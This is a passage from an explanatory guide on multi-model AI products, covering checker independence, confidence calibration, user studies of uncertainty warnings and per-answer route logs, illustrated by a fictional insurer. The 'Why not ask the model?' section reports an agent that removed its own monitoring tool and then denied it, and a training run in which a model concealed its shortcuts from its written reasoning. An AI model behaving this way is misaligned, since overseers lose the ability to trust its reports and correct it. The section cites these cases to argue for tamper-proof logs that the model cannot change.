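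The insurer can measure its own rate. It already has 200 fallback drafts for old claims, 14 of them with the wrong clause. Suppose the checking model approves 180 of the 186 correct drafts and 6 of the 14 wrong ones. Then 6 of the 186 approved drafts are wrong, or about 3%, compared with 7% before the check. The insurer can say that the check roughly halves this kind of error, but not much more, because 14 wrong drafts is a small sample and the checker's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 71%. Planting wrong clauses in old letters would provide more cases with little work, but a checker may catch a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself.

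Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for cases where nobody knows the right answer. The insurer could ask each model separately whether the policy covers the cupboards and whether it excludes them. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error, because the two answers can't both be true. But two models that both confidently say "covered" when the policy excludes the cupboards will also pass, so passing doesn't prove that the models are right.

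Along with its error rate, an operator should disclose the facts that bear on how independent the models are:

- the developer and base model of each one, or "not known" where the supplier does not say;
- whether any model saw another's answer before giving its own;
- whether they all worked from the same documents or search results;
- which model judged the answers or wrote the summary, and whether it is related to any of the others.

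The base model is the easiest of these to overlook. If the insurer's checker descends from Tarn 8B, as its small drafting model does, "checked by a second model" would be literally true but would mislead a handler. But different names in the record don't establish independence, as the Google and Writer models show. A business customer should therefore also get the co-failure rate and the share of approved drafts that were wrong, with the size and date of the test. The handler needs only the share of approved drafts that were wrong, in plain words: "A second model checked this draft. In our tests, about 3 in 100 drafts that passed still cited the wrong clause."

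## How should a product tell users that an answer may be wrong?

A claims handler who reads "about 3 in 100 drafts that passed still cited the wrong clause" knows how often the letter service goes wrong, but not which drafts are likely to be wrong. Many products therefore attach a confidence figure to each answer, such as "90% confident". The figure is useful only if answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time, and if wrong answers tend to get lower figures than right ones. A product can easily meet one condition without the other.

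### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, give the standard formula. The tester sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

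ECE = Σ (nᵢ ÷ N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and N is the total. Suppose the insurer grades 200 old drafts:

| Confidence shown | Drafts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 5 points |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, so the figures are off by six percentage points on average.

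The insurer could reduce the calibration error to zero by printing the overall share of right drafts, 80.5%, on every letter, but the handler couldn't use that figure to judge which drafts are more likely to be right. Testers therefore also measure how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones, usually with a score called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

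Something close to the 80.5% trick happens in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence figure on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. The models' own statements of confidence, once converted to probabilities, had an ECE of 0.037, better than the 0.070 for figures from repeated sampling. But the models' statements scored well because they stayed near the average. An operator choosing by ECE alone would have picked them, even though repeated sampling was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

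### Where the figure comes from

*The model's own words* are the easiest source of a confidence estimate, because the operator only has to ask for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident". The reply depends heavily on how the operator asks. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, then as one of five verbal labels, and then asked whether they would answer or pass if a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The three results barely correlated. The number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. A model with a 90% chance of being right would gain an average of 0.7 points by answering (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2), so it should never pass, but the models passed in 27% of the cases where they had given a number of 90 or higher.

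Larger models have a related problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models for an answer and a confidence rating, then had them choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice considerably better than they predicted whether the answer was right. So a high rating is partly a sign that the model will stick to its answer, and a user could easily mistake the rating for evidence that the answer is true.

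Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), however, found in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two families of models. But the test used only 100 trivia questions, and the models made nine and eight errors, so a few different answers could have changed these scores substantially. Asking again in equivalent words also moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a confidence cut-off of 0.8. A claims letter might therefore be marked for extra checking under one wording of the question but not under another.

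*Token probabilities*, which API-TAIL uses to test hosts, come from the model's calculations rather than from what it writes about itself. A low probability for the chosen answer can be a sign that the answer may be wrong. In Kumaran's tests of four models that answered without reasoning first, these probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. For models that reason first, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, probably because the uncertainty is spread over the reasoning rather than concentrated in the final answer. Tao and colleagues note that most commercial hosts withhold the probabilities.

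*Repeated sampling* works with any host. The operator needs a way to tell when two differently worded letters mean the same thing, and may pay for ten answers to show one. Ghosh and colleagues got the best sorting this way. Meyer and colleagues took only three extra samples and got AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, well below those for stated confidence. A repeated answer can still be wrong, as can an answer that several models agree on.

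*A trained estimator* learns from graded answers. One kind uses the model's internal activity. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested one on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model whose stated confidence was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.554. Token probabilities reached 0.701 and the estimator about 0.8. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about its errors that was missing from its stated percentages.

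It is also possible to train the model itself to state better figures. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model with 2p − p² when its answer was right and −p² when it was wrong, where p was the confidence it stated. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p equals q. Exaggerating and being too modest both lower the score, so the model earns most by stating its real chance of being right. The training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

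Confidence figures from a trained estimator are less reliable on unfamiliar material. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), confidence training combined with repeated sampling reduced expected calibration error to about 10 points on the kind of questions the model had trained on, but only to about 18 points on other kinds. If the insurer starts selling pet insurance, it shouldn't assume that an estimator trained on home claims still works.

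An operator can't always use all four sources. The insurer has its small model's weights, so it can use all of them for that model. It rents the large model, and if the host withholds token probabilities, the insurer can use only the model's words, repeated samples, or an estimator that judges the finished text.

### When several models share one label

Suppose the letter service prints "90% confident" on 1,000 drafts. The small model wrote 800 of them and got 80% right, and the large model wrote 200 and got 95% right. Overall, 640 + 190 = 830 drafts are right, or 83%. The label leads a reader to expect 10% of drafts to be wrong, but the small model's drafts are wrong twice that often and the large model's half that often.

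Changing the label to 83% would reduce the ECE for the whole batch from 0.07 to zero, but the label would still be 3 points too high for the small model and 12 points too low for the large one. It would also go out of date whenever the share of drafts sent to each model changed. If the router started sending 95% of drafts to the small model, the overall rate would drop to about 81% without any change in either model.

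Each route therefore needs its own calibration, where a route includes the model that writes the draft and everything that happens to the draft afterwards. Even a perfectly calibrated figure from the fallback model would describe the draft before the checking model screened it, but the handler sees the draft after screening.

A product may need to measure confidence differently for each model it uses. Tao and colleagues tested several models on short factual questions. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if unsure, its hedging words separated right from wrong answers well (0.818), but its stated confidence percentages did no better than chance (0.492). For GPT-5, the percentages worked better (0.723) than the hedging words (0.528). An operator that used the same method for both models would get a nearly useless confidence figure from one of them.

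Using one agreement threshold for every model's repeated samples has the same weakness. On Ding's science questions, GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, was wrong 28% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. The full GPT-4.1 was wrong nearly half the time at that level of agreement.

Replacing numbers with words doesn't avoid the problem. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", and compared them with how models use the same expressions. For example, models often use "possible" when their uncertainty is much lower than that of a person using the word. They propose using answers known to be right or wrong to learn a separate number for each model's use of each expression. An operator could use these numbers to replace each model's hedges with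 wording that means the same thing on every route.

Calibrating each model separately requires grading more drafts. If 90% of 200 graded drafts are right, the true rate could plausibly be about 4 points higher or lower. If the insurer splits those 200 drafts evenly among five confidence levels, the margin for each level grows to about 9 points. The fallback model writes only 200 letters a month, so the insurer would do better to label its letters with one of two confidence levels, such as "usual" and "doubtful", than with a percentage that looks exact.

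### What people make of confidence and sources

Even a well-calibrated figure can mislead people who misunderstand it. The most detailed evidence comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers from the University of Copenhagen, Meta and OpenAI. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all AI chatbot users in the United States. They collected the data between March and June 2025, so people's habits may have changed since.

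The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings within one interview. Believing that the system has already checked is the most dangerous interpretation for the insurer, because a handler who believed it would read a confident draft less carefully than one who understood that about one in seven drafts marked "85%" would be wrong.

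The survey suggests that people seldom rely on such figures now. About 95% of respondents checked chatbot answers some of the time, most often by searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot gave. The least common methods were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health questions, compared with 77% for legal questions and 42% for games and entertainment.

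In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. It concerned the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions were wrong. (The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.) Warren and colleagues compared five indicators with a plain answer:

- a label reading high or low confidence;
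- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- the high or low rating in a more prominent chat bubble;
- icons for the sources;
- source icons together with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

People used five-point scales to rate the answer's accuracy, whether they had enough information to judge it, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust and impression again.

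Before people knew whether an answer was correct, the indicators made little difference to trust. People trusted the confidence label and the source icons slightly more than the percentage, by about 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, but none of the indicators changed trust significantly compared with the plain answer. Interview preferences are evidently a poor guide to how people will react. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but participants in the experiment trusted percentages least.

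People who saw a confidence indicator gave answers marked "high" an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and answers marked "low" 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence labels without regard to whether the answers were correct, so an arbitrary "high" label raised an answer's perceived accuracy as much as being correct did. This is worrying for products with badly calibrated labels, although both differences were small.

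After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust or overall impression. Trust fell by 1.42 points when the answer had been wrong and rose by 0.45 when it had been right. It fell most when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence label, so Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may be safer. Operators should not be much reassured that the indicators' effect disappeared, because a claims handler sends the letter before learning whether the clause was right, and so relies on the first impression.

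People trusted medical answers less and thought them less accurate, whichever indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that indicators were also less effective for medical questions, but their tests give this only weak support, since the gap in perceived accuracy between "high" and "low" did not differ significantly by topic. General wariness about medicine does not help much, because a patient who distrusts the right dose and the wrong dose equally still can't tell which to take.

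The main limitation of the experiment is that participants did not have to act on the answer. They made no decision that the indicator could have improved, and they could not open the sources or ask a further question.

### Which warnings improve decisions?

The most common warning is a general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested the effect of giving structured information about the risks of using language models for health questions. The information lowered people's trust, especially when the risks concerned health, but did not make them feel more confident about deciding when to rely on the model. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without becoming surer of when to use it. The experiment measured only how people felt about their decisions, so it doesn't show whether the decisions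 improved. Still, a fixed line at the bottom of a page is unlikely to do better, because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

*Wording inside the answer* has been studied for longer. In 2024 Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues published *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment on medical questions. According to Warren and colleagues, it showed that a model's expressions of doubt change how much people trust and rely on it, and that small differences in phrasing matter a good deal. Tao and colleagues cite it as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can make people's answers more accurate. It is therefore among the few results that concern people's decisions as well as their impressions, though it predates the models people use now.

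A hedge that works in one language may fail in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), models answered the same questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and added a phrase expressing how certain they were. When GPT-4o used a phrase of near-absolute certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average was 49%. These models are old, so the rates are probably out of date.

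The second part of Rathi and colleagues' work, about readers, should stay relevant longer than the first. They asked bilingual people whether they would rely on a model's answer to a hard geography question or look it up. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese, where hedging is a normal part of speech, and the two effects cancelled out. An operator therefore has to test a translated warning again with readers of each language. In earlier work they cite, people relied even more on answers with no expression of certainty than on emphatic ones. If a product shows warnings only on some answers, users may take the absence of a warning as a guarantee.

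*Marking uncertain passages* suits long answers, in which one sentence may be wrong and the rest fine. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that marks specific phrases, ranks them by how much they need checking, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check. Eighteen people reviewed one long answer with the tool and another with a simple low, medium or high label on each sentence. They could make five checks on each answer before passing it to a colleague. With U-Lens they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, and made an average of 0.13 checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant. Six worried that the marks broke up their reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked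 text very carefully.

Simpler marks can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marks on the relations between pieces of information led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. U-Lens may have avoided this by telling people what to check and requiring them to use their checks. Warren and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers, so an operator should count both the wrong answers users accept and the correct answers they reject.

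In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, as Warren and colleagues report it, people who checked an answer's sources were better at judging when to rely on it, though they still trusted some wrong answers. Seeing sources made people more confident whether or not they opened them. Many people don't open them, and one of Warren's interviewees admitted to skipping them when in a rush. The interviewees preferred a short excerpt that opened within the answer, which makes it easier to check a source and to notice when it doesn't support the claim.

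*Abstention*, in which the product declines to answer, is the only one of these methods that works even if the user ignores every warning, but it also withholds some right answers. Cacioli trained the small Gemma model to state better confidence figures, after a first attempt had failed, and tested it on 1,000 trivia questions. It almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Withholding the answers marked 5% would have cut the number of wrong answers from about 500 to about 120, but also withheld about 110 right ones. Only 77% of the answers marked 95% were right, so the figures were good enough for deciding when to abstain but not for showing to users. The training also lowered the model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

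Guo and colleagues trained a model to flag doubtful steps while it was still reasoning, so the product could look up a fact or stop before answering. With an added detector to choose which flags to act on, the system caught 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% for the untrained model, and about one in six of its alarms was false. Neither experiment tested how users respond when a product declines to answer. They might look for a better source or ask a less careful chatbot.

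| Method | Effect on impressions | Evidence about decisions |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Risk information lowers trust | People felt no surer when to rely on the model |
| Percentage | Least initial trust in Warren and colleagues' experiment; readers disagree about its meaning | Some gains in studies of older AI systems, which Warren and colleagues cite |
| High or low label | Small effect on perceived accuracy | Warren and colleagues did not test decisions |
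| Hedging in the answer | Changes trust, depending on phrasing and language | Changes reliance; some evidence of better accuracy |
| Sources | Raise confidence even when unread | Better judgement among people who check them |
| Marked passages | Less effort with U-Lens | Less wasted checking; no proven gain in accuracy; simple word marks did not help people find errors |
| Abstention | Not tested on users here | Fewer wrong answers reach users, and fewer right ones |

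Carefully worded hedges and sources that people actually open have the best evidence of improving users' decisions, though that evidence is limited for both. Declining to answer when confidence is low can reduce the number of errors people see, provided the confidence scores are accurate. In recent experiments, disclaimers and simple labels changed users' trust but did not improve their decisions.

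### What the claims handler should see

The insurer should probably not print a percentage on each draft. Handlers would read it in different ways, and the fallback model produces too few letters to support an exact figure. In the letter about the flooded kitchen, it would be more useful to highlight the clause number and show the clause's text beside it, so handlers can check it in seconds. The notice could keep the measured error rate for that route, written as "about 3 in 100 drafts like this one", which is harder to misread than "97% confident".

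The service can abstain from part of a letter. If the plumber's report is missing from the file, it can draft the paragraph about the floor and leave the one about the cupboards blank, with a note asking for the report. For errors that are harder to spot, the insurer needs to set a minimum chance of a draft being right. If a right draft saves the handler 10 minutes and a wrong one adds an hour of work, drafting is worthwhile only when the chance of a right draft is above 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%. With the single "90% confident" label from the earlier example, the service would keep drafting on both routes, even though only 80% of the small model's drafts are right.

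The insurer can test its notice on old letters with known errors before using it on new ones. It would show the notice to only half of the handlers, then compare how many errors each group caught, how many correct drafts each made worse, and how long each took. Asking handlers whether they liked the notice would be easier, but a preference, like that of Warren's interviewees for percentages, doesn't show that a notice helps people catch errors.

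## What should be logged for each answer?

Whatever notice the service shows, some wrong letters will get past the handler, and the insurer will usually hear about them from a complaint. Suppose the policyholder with the flooded kitchen writes in six weeks after the decision. The letter cited the exclusion for slow leaks but left out the policy's exception for leaks that nobody could have seen, so the policyholder didn't know to ask whether it applied. To find out how this happened, the insurer needs to know:

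- which model wrote the draft, in which version, and which host ran it;
- which documents the model received and which tools it used;
- whether a fallback, a checking model or a safety filter affected the result;
- who reviewed the letter, and what that person saw on the screen.

Many logs hold much less than this. According to Schmalbach, an engineer will find the prompt, the reply and the token count, and perhaps a request number, a time and a model name. The rest is often scattered across several systems or held only by the host, so an investigation starts with guesses.

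### What a route receipt contains

Schmalbach proposes a *route receipt*, a short record of how a product generated one answer. The format has ten required fields. Four identify the receipt by format version, receipt number, request number and time. The other six record the type of model name (snapshot, alias, router or unknown), any fallback, any action by a safety filter, the general region of processing, whether the answer was complete, and which details were withheld.

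Optional fields record the requested model, the model that answered, the service level, the effort setting, the tools used, the number of documents found, and whether the input was too long for the model. An operator can also state how long it will keep the record and list every company that handled the request.

Several fields come in pairs, one for what the customer requested and one for what happened. For example, OpenAI sells faster "priority" processing. If a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may handle some requests at the standard speed and bill them at the standard rate. The receipt would then show "priority" as requested, "default" as delivered and "capacity" as the reason. It would also show what did not happen, such as "no fallback", so that an investigator doesn't have to guess.

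The receipt gives a reason for each withheld detail, such as privacy, security, a trade secret or a contract, and can list who may still see it. The reason can also be "not collected", so readers can tell a withheld detail from one that nobody recorded.

One receipt can serve four kinds of reader, who see different amounts of it:

| Reader | What Schmalbach would show | In the letter service |
|---|---|---|
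| User | Short labels, such as "fallback occurred" | The handler sees that a substitute wrote the draft |
| Developer | Request number, model, kinds of tool, number of documents, general reason for a fallback | An engineer sees the failed call, but no personal details |
| Administrator | Totals and trends | The claims systems manager sees that 2% of letters went to the fallback model |
| Auditor | The fullest record the rules allow, with the reason for every omission | An auditor sees the host's name and why handlers don't |

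The receipt omits the router's scoring formula, the exact safety thresholds and the model's hidden reasoning. Schmalbach expects companies to refuse any scheme that requires them to publish everything.

The format makes the model's name optional. A receipt could omit it, give "unknown" for the fallback, the filter and the region, and still pass the automatic check. An operator that adopts the format should therefore make its own list of fields that staff must fill in.

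### What the survey of eight platforms found

Schmalbach also read the public documentation of eight platforms as of 29 April 2026. Six sell access to models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google, Microsoft Foundry and OpenRouter. The other two, vLLM and SGLang, are programs that let a company run models itself. None of the eight documented a complete record of each answer's route that customers could keep.

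The services and tools below each provide part of the record needed for each answer. OpenAI and Anthropic report the service tier and any web searches, but neither provides a full record of fallbacks. Amazon reports the service tier and the model its router chose, but not the region for each request. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, names the model that answered after a fallback. vLLM and SGLang provide detailed logs to whoever runs them.

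This inconsistency is awkward for an operator with more than one supplier. The host of the insurer's fallback model may report different facts from the host of its large model. The insurer would then have good records for ordinary letters but poor records for the 200 that most need explaining.

This evidence is thin. It comes from a position paper by one independent researcher, Schmalbach, and includes no measurements of live systems. The survey can't show how often fallbacks happen or whether the reported facts are accurate. It also depends on which pages Schmalbach read. Its entry for Microsoft mentions no record for individual answers, although Microsoft's router returns the name of the chosen model with each one. The reference version of the format is on Schmalbach's own website and is not an independent standard.

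To help fill this gap, Schmalbach suggests that researchers deliberately cause errors, where a platform's terms allow it, and check whether the resulting fallback shows up in the reply, the logs or the dashboard. The insurer can test its own service the same way before launch by disconnecting the large model in a test system, sending 20 letters through and checking for 20 fallback records.

### How traces and governance tools compare

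OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for data about running software, already gives engineers a common way to record the steps of a request. Its *trace* follows one request through a system, with a separate entry, called a span, for each operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies what to record when the operation is a call to an AI model, a document search or a tool call.

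A trace of the kitchen letter would contain one span for the failed call to the large model, with the type of error, and another for the successful call to the fallback model. A third would list the documents that the search returned, with a relevance score for each. This is more detail than most route receipts would hold, but the fields for a model call do not include one for "fallback", so an engineer has to infer it from a failed call followed by a call to another model. If the *host* switched models, the trace would show a single successful call, and the only clue would be a difference between the requested model's name and the name in the reply.

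OpenTelemetry recommends recording the model name given in the reply but doesn't require it, so an operator can omit it and still follow the conventions. The provider's name is required, but it can be wrong. Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a log may list OpenAI as the provider when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry advises checking the model names and the server's address as well.

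The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Field names may still change, so an operator should note in each record which version it followed. Otherwise, a later search may miss records that use older names.

The operator can keep the detailed trace for its engineers and produce a short receipt from it for everybody else. Schmalbach similarly treats OpenTelemetry as a tool for operators and the receipt as something a user or auditor can hold.

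Some newer tools add rules about what a log must contain. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that states what an AI system may do, what it may not do and what evidence it must leave. The insurer's card might forbid sending a part-payment letter without a handler's approval, and require the handler's number and the time as evidence. An automatic check then compares the evidence the card requires with the fields the log collects. If nobody had planned to log the handler's number, the insurer would find out before launch instead of after a complaint. The check covers only the card, so the insurer still has to test that the service writes those fields.

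*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built directly on OpenTelemetry that turns traces into packages of evidence for particular articles of the EU's AI Act and adds protection against later changes. Naik and colleagues, who work at Algen.AI, point out that recording what a system did doesn't enforce any policy. If a system sent a letter to a forbidden country, a perfect log would record the breach but not prevent it. Sorting evidence by article can also make a company too confident, and Schmalbach is right to warn that a vendor could produce plenty of route data while making poor routing choices.

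### The record for one letter

Here is what the insurer might keep for the letter about the kitchen. The names are again fictional.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Letter 88213, 14 October 2026, 10:42 |
| Instructions to the model | Version 31 |
| Model requested | Corrie Large, snapshot of 14 August 2026 |
| Model used | Beck 2, snapshot of 30 June 2026, from Beck AI (as reported by the host) |
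| Fallback | Yes; the large model's host was overloaded |
| Host and country | Northway Cloud, Netherlands; on the approved list |
| Documents | Handler's notes; claim form; 2025 policy wording, clauses 4.1 to 4.7 |
| Tools | Document search, once; no web search |
| Input | Within the model's limit; nothing left out |
| Output | Complete |
| Check by second model | claims-checker, version 5; changed "clause 4.2" to "clause 4.7" and nothing else |
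| Safety filter | Ran; changed nothing |
| Handler's screen | The draft, the notice about the substitute model (version 2) and the text of clause 4.7 |
| Human review | Handler 207 opened the draft at 10:44 and approved it at 10:51 without edits |
| Texts | Draft and final letter in the claims system, with their fingerprints |
| Withheld | Host's name, from handlers, under contract |

Schmalbach's format has no standard fields for the version of the instructions, the second model's check, the handler's screen or the human review, but the insurer can record them in the section for additions. These additions matter because a company's own instructions can cause an error as easily as a change of model can.

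With this record, the insurer can rule out most of the explanations for the missing exception in a few minutes:

| Possible explanation | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| The developer updated the model under the same name | The name belongs to a snapshot |
| The fallback model had room for only part of the material | Nothing was left out of the input |
| A web page misled the model | It did not search the web |
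| The letter reached a length limit before the exception | The output was complete |
| The second model deleted the exception | It changed only the clause number |
| The safety filter deleted it | The filter changed nothing |
| The handler deleted it | The handler made no edits |

The list of retrieved documents probably shows why the answer left out the exception. The search returned clauses 4.1 to 4.7, but the exception is in clause 4.8. Neither the fallback model nor the checking model received that clause, so a better model would have left out the exception too. The handler's screen showed only clause 4.7.

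Without the record, the insurer would probably have blamed the substitute model and perhaps paid for a better one. To make sure, it can give the large model the same documents several times, and then again with clause 4.8 added. Repeated runs won't match exactly, but a consistent difference would settle the matter. The insurer can then search the log for other letters that relied on clause 4.7 without clause 4.8. Most of those policyholders will never have complained, because they don't know about the exception either. (Whether the handler decided the claim correctly is a separate question.)

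Schmalbach's own example shows the same kind of error with a different cause. A fictional company's contract summary omits an exception. The receipt rules out a fallback and a lower level of service, and shows that the company tested one version of the model in March but the alias pointed to a newer version when the error occurred. The remedy is to pin the version, which would not help the insurer.

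The insurer can't rule out model substitution from this record, because the host supplied the name "Beck 2". The insurer should mark which facts its own software observed and which came from a supplier, as the table does for the model's name.

### Why not ask the model?

Asking the model why it left out the exception would be quicker than reading a log, but less reliable. The model would be answering a new question, and its explanation could be plausible without matching what happened. Models are unreliable even about their own names, as Tian's tests of DeepSeek showed.

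AI models can also be wrong about what they have just done. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had removed a monitoring tool from a program it was working on and then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for this. A user who relied on the agent's answer would have believed that the monitoring was still there, whether or not the agent meant to deceive them.

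An operator has reason to be cautious about saving a model's written reasoning as the explanation for its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning. The model came to mention its shortcuts less often, although signs of shortcuts in its work became more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. No production model came out of that run, so the figures are of little use for judging the insurer's models, but they show that reasoning with no mention of a shortcut is poor evidence that the model didn't take one.

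The software around the models should therefore write the log. The router records its choice, the search tool records what it found, and the interface records what it displayed. No model should have permission to change those records or turn off logging. The insurer can also compare the number of letters it sent with the number of records. If it sent 10,000 letters in a month but has only 9,990 records, someone should investigate the ten missing records.

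A supplier's records can't replace the operator's own. OpenAI monitors some agents for actions that go against the user's instructions and can alert the operator. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that these alerts are not a complete audit history, and that the reason for an alert can be blank, for instance when the customer has asked OpenAI not to keep its data. OpenAI tells operators to keep the request and response IDs, the tool calls and their own application's records. The IDs are worth keeping even for ordinary letters, because they let the operator match its own record to the supplier's.

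### How to show that nobody changed the log

After a complaint, somebody at the insurer may have a reason to change the record. A handler who approved a draft in five seconds might prefer the log to show seven minutes. One protection is to link the records with the fingerprints that developers use to sign models. Each new fingerprint covers the record and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprintₙ = hash(recordₙ + fingerprintₙ₋₁)

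If somebody changes record 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find where it stops matching. Traccia uses a ledger of this general kind, with the standard hash function SHA-256.

A person who controls the whole log can still change record 500 and recompute all the later fingerprints, or delete the last few records without breaking the chain. The insurer should therefore send the newest fingerprint every day to its auditor or someone else outside the claims department. A forger would then have to change that copy too.

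An auditor can use the chain to check that nobody has altered a record since the auditor received the fingerprint, but not that the record was accurate when it was written. If a fault in the service records "no fallback" for every letter, even when one was used, checking the chain won't reveal the error.

### Who may read the log, and for how long?

Claims letters contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and a log that copies them stores this data a second time with weaker protection. By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers. Operators can choose to record these texts in the trace, an option OpenTelemetry considers best for cases such as test systems. For live products with sensitive data, it recommends storing the texts elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace, so that operators can give different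 people access to each.

This suits the insurer because its claims system already holds the letters. An engineer who wants to know why fallbacks doubled on Tuesday can read the routes without opening any claims. A complaints investigator can open the texts for one claim, and the claims system records who opened them and when.

Removing the texts doesn't make the log anonymous. A letter number can be traced to a person, and a safety filter's category may reveal that the claim mentioned self-harm. The log also contains data about staff, such as the seven minutes that handler 207 spent on the kitchen letter. Those times may help explain an error, but a manager could also use them to rank handlers by speed, which would encourage them to read less carefully. The insurer should decide beforehand who may see the times and for what purpose, and tell the handlers.

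Naik and colleagues present their fingerprints as a way to produce evidence without invading privacy. That works reasonably well for a whole letter, but not for a policy number, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all possible policy numbers and look for a match. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each text before computing the fingerprint. It keeps the random number with the text and deletes both together, after which no one can learn anything useful from the fingerprint and the chain remains intact.

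How long to keep records depends mainly on how long people take to complain. The kitchen complaint came after six weeks, so a log deleted after 30 days would not have helped. Mavračić's check rejects a card whose retention period is shorter than the interval between reviews. This prevents a company from deleting records before anyone has looked at them, but a card that sets both periods to one day would pass. The insurer should start with how long its own complaints take to arrive. Some laws also set a minimum retention period.

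Different parts of the record can be kept for different periods. The route contains few personal details and may be useful for years, whereas extra copies of drafts and search results could be deleted much sooner. Schmalbach's format has a field for the retention period, including a value for records under an "audit hold". When a complaint arrives, the insurer can use that value to stop the scheduled deletion of that letter's record. It must also keep old editions of the policy wording so that a reference such as "clause 4.7" can still be looked up.

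### What it costs to log too much

Storage is the obvious cost of logging, but it is small for the insurer. If a route record takes 2 kilobytes, 10,000 letters a month need 20 megabytes. Also keeping everything that four models read and wrote, at 50 kilobytes per model, raises that to 2 gigabytes, which is still cheap. The difference matters more for a chatbot with 100 million answers a month, which would need 20 terabytes for the full logs instead of 200 gigabytes for route records alone.

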